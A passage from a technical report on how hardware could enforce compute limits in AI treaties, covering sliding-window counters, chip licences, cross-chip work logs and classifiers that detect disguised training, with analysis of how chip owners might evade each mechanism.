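The box means "at every moment", and ∀c. ∀s. means "for every chip c and every sum s". work(c, a) means that chip c did an amount a of work, and ts(τ) gives the minute τ when it did. The black diamond covers the work done in the last 43,200 minutes, which is 30 days. SUM adds up the amounts for each chip separately and puts the total in s. The arrow and the condition after it require s to be at most B.

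The formula needs the minute τ because the logic collects past events into a set, and a set cannot contain the same item twice. The paper gives the example of Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5 and another 3 at time 8. Without timestamps, the two withdrawals of 3 merge into one and the sum is 12 instead of 15.

On a chip, the error could be very large. An H100 running steadily at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP every minute. If all 43,200 readings in a month were identical, the formula without timestamps would count only one minute of computation for the whole month. Even with timestamps, two equal jobs recorded separately in the same minute would count as one unless each had another identifier.

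Both versions of the formula look like a 30-day limit, so a negotiator could sign the wrong one by mistake, or a rival could propose it deliberately. Schneider recommends checking whether a formal rule matches what people intended by deriving its consequences, running it on sample cases or building a prototype. Here, one sample month with identical readings would reveal the mistake.

The monitoring program of Basin and colleagues keeps a list of past results for each part of a formula that refers to time, and deletes results once they are too old to matter. With one reading a minute, it would hold up to 43,200 entries per chip for this rule. It reports violations but does not block anything. It also rejects some formulas the logic allows, because they could have infinitely many violations at one moment, which the program could never finish listing.

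### The memory cost of a 30-day window

A device built for this one rule can use a simpler method. It stores one number for each minute of the past 30 days, together with a running total. Each minute, it adds the new reading to the total, subtracts the reading that has just become too old and writes the new one in its place. The 43,200 numbers take up about 346 kB at 8 bytes each. A minute's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fits into 8 bytes, but the running total could reach 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs 9 bytes.

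No cleverer program can use much less memory if the total must be exact. Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002) note in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* that even in the simplest case, where each reading is 0 or 1, exact counting takes memory proportional to the length of the window. To see why, suppose the chip now sits idle. Each minute one old reading leaves the window, and the count falls by one if that reading was a 1. Anyone who wrote down the counts over the next 30 days could reconstruct the chip's entire record, so the device must have been storing all of it. A device that enforces a cap needs much the same information, since the allowance left at any moment is the cap minus the count.

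If the parties accept a small error, the device can save memory by storing hourly readings, which take only 720 numbers, or about 6 kB, for a 30-day window. The window will usually begin partway through an hour, so the total is uncertain by up to one hour's use. If the device keeps one extra number and counts the oldest hour in full, it never undercounts. With a limit of 144 hours of full-speed work in any 30 days, a fifth of what the chip could do, the device might stop the chip up to an hour early, an error of at most 0.7% of the limit.

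Datar and colleagues devised the exponential histogram, which can use less memory for long windows. It groups units of work into buckets whose sizes are powers of two, with small buckets for recent work and large ones for older work. For each bucket, the device stores the bucket's size and the time of its most recent unit. When there are too many buckets of one size, the device merges the two oldest of that size.

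Suppose the method allows at most two buckets of each size. After ten units of work, the buckets, from oldest to newest, hold 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. An eleventh unit makes three buckets of size 1, so the two oldest merge into one of size 2. That makes three buckets of size 2, so the two oldest of those merge into one of size 4. The buckets now hold 4, 4, 2 and 1.

Only the oldest bucket can straddle the edge of the window. In the example, at least one of its four units is still inside, so the true count is between 8 and 11. The method counts half of that bucket and gives an estimate of 9. To keep the relative error below ε, let k be 1/ε rounded up, and allow k/2 + 1 buckets of each size. For a window of N readings, each between 0 and R, the method then needs at most

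(k/2 + 1) × (log₂(2NR/k + 1) + 1)

buckets of about log₂ N + log₂(log₂ N + log₂ R) bits each. The memory therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of N, where exact counting grows with N itself. Datar and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better by more than a constant factor.

For a 30-day window of one-minute readings from 0 to 1,000, with an error of 1%, the formula gives at most 1,057 buckets, or about 2.8 kB. But an estimate that can be too low would let some excess work through, so a treaty device should probably count the oldest bucket in full, which doubles the possible error. Bringing the error back to 1% takes about 5 kB, almost as much as the hourly readings need, and the hourly method is much easier to inspect.

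The histogram gains so little here because it keeps the *relative* error small even when the chip has done almost nothing, while a cap needs accuracy only near the limit. *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues, 2016) considers errors of up to a fixed share, ε, of the whole window. It shows that for readings of 0 or 1, any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε + log W bits, where W is the number of readings in the window. If the permitted error is one hour in 30 days, 1/ε is 720, so the minimum is about 100 bytes, up to a constant factor.

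Datar and colleagues also describe a version that saves memory by rounding the timestamps. This version may count work over as little as half the intended window, so a 30-day limit could in effect become a 15-day one. That error might be acceptable in network statistics, but it would not be acceptable in a treaty.

### Reset counters and token buckets

Two common substitutes each need to store only a couple of numbers. A *reset counter*, like the monthly one described earlier, returns to zero at the start of each period. If the period is as long as the window, a window can overlap at most two periods, so the most an owner can use within one window is exactly twice the limit. To guarantee no more than B in any 30 days, the parties would have to set the monthly allowance to B/2, and an owner with steady needs would get half of what the rule permits.

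Shorter periods waste less of the limit. Any 30 days overlap at most 31 calendar days, so a daily allowance of B/31 keeps usage within the limit, and a steady user can still use almost 97% of it. The daily allowance is a problem for owners who need to do a lot of work at once.

A *token bucket* holds up to b units of permission and refills at a rate r until it is full. Each unit of work removes one unit of permission, and the chip stops when the bucket is empty. The device stores the current level and the time of the last update. At the start of any window of length W the bucket contains at most b, and it gains at most rW during the window, so the chip can do at most b + rW. A strict limit of B therefore requires

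b + rW ≤ B.

A bucket as large as the monthly limit that refills at a rate of one bucket per month (b = B and r = B/W) does not enforce the limit, because it permits 2B in the worst case, just like the reset counter.

The table compares strict versions of each method, again with a limit of 144 hours of full-speed work in any 30 days. A token bucket's longest burst exceeds the bucket's size because the bucket refills a little while the chip is running.

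| Method | Longest full-speed burst | Steady use per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rolling window | 144 hours | 144 hours |
| Monthly counter, 72 hours | 72 hours, or 144 across a reset | 72 hours |
| Daily counter, 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours, or 9.3 across midnight | 139 hours |
| Token bucket of 12 hours, refilling 4.4 hours a day | 15 hours | 132 hours |
| Token bucket of 72 hours, refilling 2.4 hours a day | 80 hours | 72 hours |
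| Token bucket of 120 hours, refilling 0.8 hours a day | 124 hours | 24 hours |

A company that serves customers at a constant rate would lose little with the smallest token bucket. One that trains a model for five days and then does nothing for a month would need the largest bucket, which would take 150 days to refill once emptied. The exact window suits both companies. The substitutes are worth using mainly if the device can protect only a few numbers or if inspectors insist on the simplest possible program, because hourly readings come so close to the exact window with only 6 kB of memory.

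### Assumptions behind the theory

All these guarantees depend on accurate measurements. Schneider assumes that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of what the system does, and warns that this is hard to arrange. His rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way a program might send one. A compute limit likewise depends on metering every part of the chip that can do arithmetic. If the meter misses a tenth of the operations, a limit of 144 hours permits 160 hours.

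The theory also assumes that the system under observation cannot change the monitor's memory. An owner who could erase that memory would get the whole allowance back each time. A small token bucket would limit the gain from each erasure to at most the bucket's capacity, b.

The automata described here also observe a single stream of events, whereas a data centre has thousands of chips. Schneider suggests giving each machine in a network its own automaton, which works well when each rule concerns events on one machine but less well when a rule limits the total across all machines. Suppose 1,000 chips are allowed a combined 144,000 chip-hours in any 30 days. Limiting each chip to 144 hours would enforce this, but it would also block a job that ran 250 chips for 500 hours each, which uses only 125,000 chip-hours. To allow that job and still enforce the joint limit, the chips would have to pool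 their readings or transfer unused allowance to one another over a network that the owner controls.

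## Chip designs that use licences, allowances and expiry dates

If a chip counts up towards a limit, its owner has a reason to erase the count. Several published designs avoid this problem by counting down. The chip cannot work until an issuer grants it an allowance in a signed licence, and each operation uses up part of that allowance. Erasing the count stops the chip from running. The designs differ mainly in what the chip must store while its power is off.

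### Offline licensing

Two reports from January 2024 introduced the idea. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called it offline licensing. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's scheme drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches processor features on or off.

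Both reports were broad surveys. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gave a detailed design simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor's work. Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts just under a week, and a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time.

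When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its storage. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a sensible amount and carries the issuer's signature. It then records the licence's number, adds the granted cycles to its meter and starts work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Cycles are a crude measure of work because a nearly idle cycle counts the same toward the limit as a busy one, in which the chip in the example above performs about 600,000 operations. A limit in cycles therefore caps the FLOP a chip can perform but doesn't measure how many it performs.

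This design has to keep only one value through a power cut, the highest licence number used so far. Otherwise the owner could use the same licence forever. Ordinary flash memory is not secure enough, because the owner could roll it back by restoring an older copy of the record. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, since the older copy has a valid signature too. Petrie suggests fuses, which are tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore. Many chips already use them to reject outdated firmware.

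An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it has 100 and burns one for each licence, each licence must last at least 18 days for the fuses to cover a five-year life. An issuer that wanted to stop the chip might then have to wait 18 days.

Petrie also describes a version for chips with no suitable memory. At start-up the chip generates a request containing random data, and the owner forwards it to the issuer. The issuer signs a reply that is valid only for that request, so it can't be reused for the next one, which will contain different data. This chip doesn't have to keep a record of past licences, but it has to send messages as well as receive them.

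### Security blocks and the usage allowance

In the firmware version, a physical attack on one component might unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

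Each block works in the following way:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation the block lets through lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

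The random number generator takes about 70 transistors, and the circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors. A whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The issuer's public key is part of the circuit, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret.

Ansari compares this with a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. The blocks provide redundancy but have no shared protective boundary.

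Rival states might not trust the random number generator, because its integrity is hard to verify. If a manufacturer secretly made it repeat numbers, an old licence would work again. Petrie therefore describes a variant in which the block combines its own ID with a count of the licences it has used. The count is stored in antifuses, bits that the chip can write only once. Each licence uses one bit, so daily licences for five years need about 2,000 bits. An ordinary counter could reach 2,000 with 11 bits, but it would have to switch them back and forth, which antifuses do not allow.

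Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable the supply. The count would then stay the same, and the block would accept the old licence again. To prevent this, the block could check that it has written the new bit before raising the allowance.

A third variant avoids cryptography in case someone finds a way to break it. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. Petrie expects about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had kept all of those licences would still need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next one, or roughly a year at one guess per second. But every restart requires a new licence, so an owner who restarted the chip daily would know over 80% of the secret within a year and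 would have to guess only about eight bits of the next licence. The issuer would have to ration licences to keep this variant secure.

Each block counts the operations that pass through it rather than the chip's total FLOP, so a job that relies heavily on one block would exhaust that block's allowance first. The allowance also covers everything the chip does, whereas the draft treaties set a total for each training run. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or approved workloads.

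### Moving the total from the chip to the issuer

The blocks do not store a lifetime total, but they can still enforce one. At any time,

work done = amount issued − allowance left on the chip − allowance lost in power cuts.

The last two quantities are never negative, so the chip can never do more work than the issuer has licensed. If the issuer stops signing when the amount issued reaches B, the chip stays within a cumulative budget of B. The issuer tracks the total, and the chip stores a small counter, which it can lose without exceeding the budget.

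Splitting a yearly budget into weekly allowances barely reduces the size of the counter a chip needs, but it lets the chip keep that counter in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a yearly budget of 2,600 hours needs a 73-bit counter, and a weekly allowance of 50 hours needs a 68-bit one.

Suppose the issuer pays out those 2,600 hours in 52 weekly licences of 50 hours each. The first four weeks might go like this:

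| Week | What happens | Hours worked | Hours left on the chip | Issued so far | Worked so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip uses its whole allowance | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | The power fails after 20 hours of work | 20 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | The owner has little work to do | 35 | 15 | 150 | 105 |
| 4 | The chip uses its whole allowance | 65 | 0 | 200 | 170 |

The issuer has recorded 200 hours, but the chip has worked for only 170 because the power failure destroyed 30. If nothing else goes wrong, the owner will get at most 2,570 hours in the year. The owner might ask for the 30 hours back, but the issuer cannot tell whether the power failed. If it accepted such claims without evidence, an owner could make one every week, gain 1,560 extra hours over the year and exceed the budget by 60%.

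Before a planned shutdown, the chip could cancel its remaining allowance and sign a statement of the amount cancelled. Signing would require a secret key, which Petrie's main design avoids, and a sudden power failure would leave no time to sign. A simpler remedy is to issue smaller licences. With daily licences of about seven hours, an owner who uses them as they arrive loses little in any one failure.

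The issuer's record is also a poor measure of how much a rival is computing, because an owner who collects every licence and leaves the chips idle looks the same as one who runs them at full speed.

Weekly licences do not limit the work done in any one week. In Petrie's design, unused allowance stays on a chip that remains powered, so after ten idle weeks it could run for 500 hours without a break. If unused allowance expired at the end of each week, the issuer could use licences to enforce a rolling 30-day cap. Any 30 days overlap at most six licence weeks, so the issuer would have to keep the total of any six consecutive licences within the cap, which requires a record of only the previous five amounts. A steady user would get about 71% of the cap, or almost 97% if the licences were daily.

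Rivals then have to trust the issuer's records. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a licence proves that the issuer signed it, but it is harder to prove that the issuer has not signed others. For firmware updates, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and keeps a record. The same approach could work for licences. The processor would need the lasting, rollback-proof memory that the chips no longer need, but inspectors would have to examine only a few such processors instead of hundreds of thousands of chips.

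The table compares the designs with a chip that stores its own total.

| Design | Record of past use kept without power | Must the chip send data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with its own budget | Total work done | No |
| Firmware with numbered licences | Highest licence number used | No |
| Firmware with random requests | None | Yes |
| Blocks with random nonces | None | Yes |
| Blocks with a licence count | One bit per licence | Not necessarily, as the issuer can predict the next nonce |

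Some data centres have no outside connection, for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these data centres could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out. This would work with numbered licences but not with random nonces, which the chip has to send out. Petrie estimates that sending the nonces would take about 10 kB and acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an owner would find it hard to check that the chip wasn't sending out secrets.

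### Expiry by clock and by cycle count

When an issuer stops signing, the chips can still use whatever allowance they have left. A licence can expire at a set time, which requires a secure clock, or after a set number of cycles. Petrie and Aarne note that with a cycle count, an owner could secretly leave the chips unused to save up time, and they suggest requiring usage reports. Petrie had proposed a similar remedy for owners who stockpile licence files. Before granting more, the regulator could demand signed evidence from the chip that it had used the earlier ones.

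An owner of 100,000 H100s who saved 50 hours of allowance on each chip could do 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the issuer stopped signing. That is 18 times the limit that the draft by Scher and colleagues sets for a training run. A clock would stop the owner from saving several weeks' allowance, but the chips could still use up a fresh weekly licence in about two days.

To keep the remaining work below 10²⁴ FLOP, the issuer could leave each chip with no more than 2.8 hours of allowance at any time. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and each block needed its own licence, the issuer would have to sign a billion licences every 2.8 hours, or 100,000 per second. Fewer blocks would make this easier. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day.

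A chip could also stop its owner from saving up allowance without needing a clock that runs when the power is off. The allowance would fall with every cycle while the chip was on, even if it was idle, and would be erased when the chip was switched off. The nonces would have to expire too, or the owner could leave the chip on and keep a signed licence for later. The chip would still need a cycle counter that the owner could not slow down.

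### Forced updates and binding commitments

A licence can also force the owner to install new rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence should specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware won't run. An owner with a three-month licence could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would speed up changes but make more work for operators.

Aarne and Petrie consider giving the update itself a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first, after which the device locks. If the parties could not agree on the next update, every chip would stop, and any party with a veto could use this threat to extract concessions. The parties could avoid this by letting a subset of them extend the current version. But a state might then agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could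 not detect that a newer version existed.

An owner can also restrict its own chips for a fixed period by making an irrevocable *binding commitment*, and the device can prove to others that it has accepted one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rivals could make matching commitments and promise to renew them some time before they expire. If two states promised to renew a month early, one that failed to do so would give the other a month's warning.

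It is hard to make the chips enforce the promise to renew, or a commitment that depends on the other side making one. The parties could instead proceed in rounds. Each might bind a tenth of its chips, check that the other had done the same, and then bind another tenth.

Binding commitments need more protection than licences do, because a chip stops when it loses its allowance but is no longer bound by a commitment when it loses the record of it. The device therefore needs memory that survives power cuts and a clock that the owner cannot move forward. The parties could avoid these requirements by using chips that run only with a licence and writing the rule into each licence, but the owner would then depend on an issuer again.

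### What a chip may do without a licence

A chip whose licence has lapsed could fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules that permits some computation whatever the issuer does. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It might consist of the exemptions mentioned earlier, for small clusters with slow outside connections and for jobs the authorities have permanently approved. These rules suit a chip that has lost contact with its issuer, because the chip can check them without a clock or a record of past use.

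RAND's fallback to 1% of normal speed is another kind of baseline, but it is weak without a limit on cluster size. At that speed, 100,000 H100s can still do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s together and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. A cluster of 16 H100s at full speed would take about two years.

Under a generous baseline, most chips that serve customers might never need a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the authorities could approve the most popular models, so that developers would need licences only for the chips they use to build new ones. Permanent approval is risky, however, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. An owner could also keep a flawed baseline indefinitely by refusing every update. Petrie and Aarne add that the baseline's level is hard to choose. Licences control little if it is too high, and the baseline hardly helps the owner if it is too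 low.

### A signed budget under a fixed ceiling

A more recent proposal, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), combines a licence with a limit that the issuer cannot raise. It would let people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing power the agent may use. In each period, supporters and opponents contribute a special currency to their side, and a formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If there is enough support, the agent receives a licence that specifies the model, a budget, a start and end time, and a policy. The budget grows with net support up to a maximum, which outside experts set and the hardware enforces.

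Chandra and colleagues separate a slow process, in which people decide on the licence and sign it, from a fast one, in which the chip meters each use without contacting anyone. They require the budget to be in a unit the hardware can measure, such as FLOP or running time. Their paper presents a mathematical model that relies on the earlier chip designs. It excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is what most of the treaty drafters are worried about.

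The ceiling would still be useful in a treaty, because it would limit what a dishonest issuer or a thief with the signing key could authorize in each licence, but it would not limit how many licences they could sign. If weekly licences were capped at 60 hours, a thief could keep the chip running continuously by signing three a week. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse a second licence for the same week. It would therefore need a record of the licences it had already accepted, and that record would have to survive a power cut. A ceiling on speed or cluster size would hold no matter who had the key, and the chip could enforce it without lasting memory.

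### The objection that a licence is an off-switch

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if a chip needs a licence for all work, the requirement is "effectively a remote off-switch". According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disablement is that it would concentrate geopolitical leverage in one place, which many states would find unacceptable. Treaty drafters disagree on whether to use it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include offline licensing through firmware and four include kill-switches. Only one, a long catalogue of possible measures, includes both.

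Chips could also stop by accident. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. A network failure could prevent licences from arriving. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places, making licences last for days, and preparing to deliver licences by satellite or on physical storage devices.

Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that no single state could shut down a chip, although any one of them could then keep it running. A baseline ruleset would also limit the harm an issuer could do. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a decision to halt an agent trigger a pause and a review with due process instead of an instant shutdown. That would restrain an issuer that followed the procedure, but the chip could not verify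 that the issuer had done so.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some kind of oversight anyway. This is a reason to compare licences with other forms of control, but it doesn't show that licences are the least threatening. An agreement based on verification alone, for example, would give no state the power to switch off another's chips. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for its rival's chips, it might be able to exploit a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism to restrict those chips.

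A state with a six-month stock of licences would have time to negotiate or find other chips if the issuer cut it off. But it could also use that stock to keep running its chips after breaking the agreement. With 100,000 H100s, six months of licences would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than even the most permissive of the draft treaties would allow for a single training run.

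## Rules that depend on facts outside one chip

A licence limits what one chip may do, but the draft treaties limit the computation that goes into one model, and a developer could train a model on 100,000 chips. No single chip's counter can show the model's total, or whether the chip's work is exempt, for example because the chip is serving customers instead of training. Enforcing the limit or applying the exemption therefore requires information from outside the chip and some basis for trusting it.

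### Adding up the work of many chips

The simplest method is bookkeeping, in which the developer declares how many chips it has and what they are doing. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to cheat. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre serves customers when all of it is training one model, or it could present the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. Their alternative follows data from chip to chip and counts every operation that could have influenced the result, regardless of how the developer describes the work.

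A component called the interlock does the counting. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can tell how many operations its own chip has done, whether from the chip's performance counters, from the code or roughly from power use. The method then has four steps:

1. The owner switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
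2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. The interlock raises the count as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its whole log ahead of the data. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

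The total for a piece of data is the sum of all the counts in its log.

The log avoids counting work twice, which a single running total would sometimes do, though the running total would be simpler. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. With a running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although the chips have done only 3,000. With the log, B sends back "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A already has an entry for its own work, so it adds only B's, and the total is 3,000.

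Chips exchange results constantly during training, so adding their totals at each exchange would count the same work repeatedly, and the error would grow fast. If two chips each did one unit of work per step and then added each other's totals to their own, both would show 2,046 units after ten steps, although together they had done 20. If each kept the larger of the two totals instead, both would show 10. With 100,000 chips, keeping the larger total would miss almost all the work.

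Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes up about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally send one another. A network link of 800 gigabits per second would carry the log in 0.3 milliseconds. The log would add a lot of data to short messages, but devices along the way could summarize the counts for groups of chips.

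The log counts work that *could* have contributed to a result, so it may overcount. A chip that has served customers for 30 days at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adds 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to the count when it joins a training run. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would start with a count of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the owner would want to restart them first. The log can also miss work. If 100 chips each attempt a problem and only the successful one sends its answer on, the log omits the work of the other 99. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap.

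During a long transfer, the chip may keep computing after the interlock has sent the log, so the end of the transfer could reflect work that the log omits. To prevent this, the interlock adds a margin to its own count in advance and stops the transfer if the chip uses up the margin.

When data leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed certificate containing the full log. This would help with the rule, discussed earlier, that counts the computation behind AI-generated training data, because the computation recorded in the certificate would be added to the new total. Petrie and colleagues would also let devices turn detailed records into less revealing ones. A record that three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP could become a statement that the result took X + Y + Z FLOP, and then a statement that it took less than L.

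A device would enforce a limit by refusing to combine results whose joint total exceeded it. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, an owner could train two models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each on separate chips, but no chip could merge them.

Rollback is less of a problem for this log than for a budget counter. If the certificate is tied to the data, an owner who restores an older log must also restore the older model, which did take less work. But a single broken device could do far more damage. Defeating the licence check on one chip frees only that chip, whereas a defeated interlock could receive a nearly finished model and send it on with an almost empty log. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB and could pass through an 800-gigabit-per-second link in two seconds. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask only that nobody can tamper with a *large number* of devices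 unnoticed. This count would need a stricter standard, because its trusted base includes every guarantee processor in the cluster.

### Earlier work hidden in outside data

Data from outside the cluster may arrive without a log. An owner could therefore train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips and load the saved model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering.

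As a remedy, the interlock would record the size of each outside file and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who has inspected the same file could then sign the hash to confirm that people, not an AI system, produced it. The auditor might check random samples and trace their sources.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* how a developer could show where its data came from. The developer could give the data's position in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied it or, for synthetic data, hand over the program that generated it. None of these is conclusive, because someone could plant a hidden message in a public dataset and a supplier could collude with the developer. Inspectors could insist on datasets too old to contain recent work, but the developer's models might then perform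 worse.

Petrie and Aarne's other remedy is a delay. The device would accept a file only if an auditor or a public blockchain showed that the file's hash had existed for a certain time. In their example, the device stops each run at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the owner must wait three months before continuing from the saved model. They conclude that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine waits, which total 27 months. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the runs themselves would add almost four months.

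A much shorter delay could stop an owner from secretly linking two clusters that are training at the same time. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds might be enough, because chips that train together normally exchange results very often. The delay would do less against training methods that exchange results only occasionally.

Customers' questions can't wait three months, and auditors can't inspect each one. The devices would therefore admit small amounts of unexplained data and log the running total, so that an owner could not bring in a large file piece by piece. The allowance would have to be far below 200 GB, the size of the model in the earlier example. Even a few gigabytes of text written by an earlier model could pass on some of what that model had learned, so a size limit would not stop laundering completely.

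These remedies add the auditors, their signing keys and a source of dates to the trusted base. An auditor who approved one false file could remove as much work from the total as a broken interlock could.

### How a device could recognize exempt work

Most of the draft treaties restrict training but allow inference, so a device that enforced them would often have to tell the two apart. The most direct evidence is an authority's signature on the hashes of a program and model it has approved. The device leaves signed jobs out of the total. Checking the signature is easy, but the device must also confirm that the chip is running the approved program and nothing else.

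Petrie and Aarne suggest letting owners use the chip only through a framework with a limited set of commands. If no command could change a model's weights, for example, an owner could run models but not train them. Developers would have to adapt their software, and the framework would become part of the trusted base. Existing tools such as PyTorch could be a starting point, but security was not necessarily one of their design goals.

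In a more flexible method, the developer declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each transfer of data. These declarations form a *compute graph*, which records every step that led to each piece of data. The guarantee processor recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results to check that the declarations are true. Another program then searches the graph for signs of training.

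Having the developer declare the whole graph in advance does not work for models that use different parts of their network for different inputs, so Petrie and Aarne recommend declaring each operation as the chip performs it. They estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kB of declarations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second, or 86 TB a day, which is too much for every device to store, so the devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves. Petrie and Aarne expect the description language and its checking system to take about 20 person-years to develop.

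An exemption for small clusters requires less information about the work itself. Guarantee processors can authenticate the devices they exchange data with, so they can establish how many chips are linked. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry enough text to serve customers but not the numerical updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical inspection and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the owner's code.

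If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes per token, the cluster needs to send out about 0.5 MB per second. At that rate, one uncompressed 200 GB update for the model in the earlier example would take four and a half days. The cluster could still train a model by itself despite the slow connection. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days. To prevent this, an exempt cluster would have to be smaller, or its exemption would have to expire.

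Finally, a classifier infers the type of work from physical signs such as power use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but with cooperative owners. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% accuracy by measuring the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. The 930 recordings lasted five seconds each and covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Gargiulo tested the classifier on models absent from its training data, but nobody was trying to disguise the work.

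Disguise can make classifiers much less accurate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the routine readings Nvidia chips report about themselves. The tests covered nine chip models and 152 workloads, 59 of which were training disguised as something else. Accuracy was 98.2% overall but only 43% to 87% in the adversarial tests. Random guessing between training and other work would be right half the time. Gargiulo adds that an owner could falsify the readings themselves, which is a reason to measure the current with a separate probe.

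In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in a data centre's power use as its chips go through each training step together. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the owner did not try to hide them. Of the eight ways of hiding they tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale training, hiding this way required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

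An inspector may accept a day's delay in classifying work, but 100,000 H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours. To be safe, an enforcing device would have to count all work at first and subtract the exempt work once the classifier was confident. The owner would therefore need some spare allowance to keep serving customers until then.

Classifiers also create a conflict between secrecy and inspection. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner who has the classifier can keep modifying a forbidden job until it passes. Hiding the classifier would make this harder, but rival states need to inspect everything in the trusted base. Inspectors could partly address this by keeping old measurements and re-examining them with improved classifiers, so an owner who evaded detection at first could not be sure of escaping it later.

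| Evidence of exemption | What the device checks | What joins the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload | The signature and the program running on the chip | The signing key and the framework that controls the chip |
| Declared compute graph | A random sample of the declared operations | The description language, the sampling method and the program that analyses the graph |
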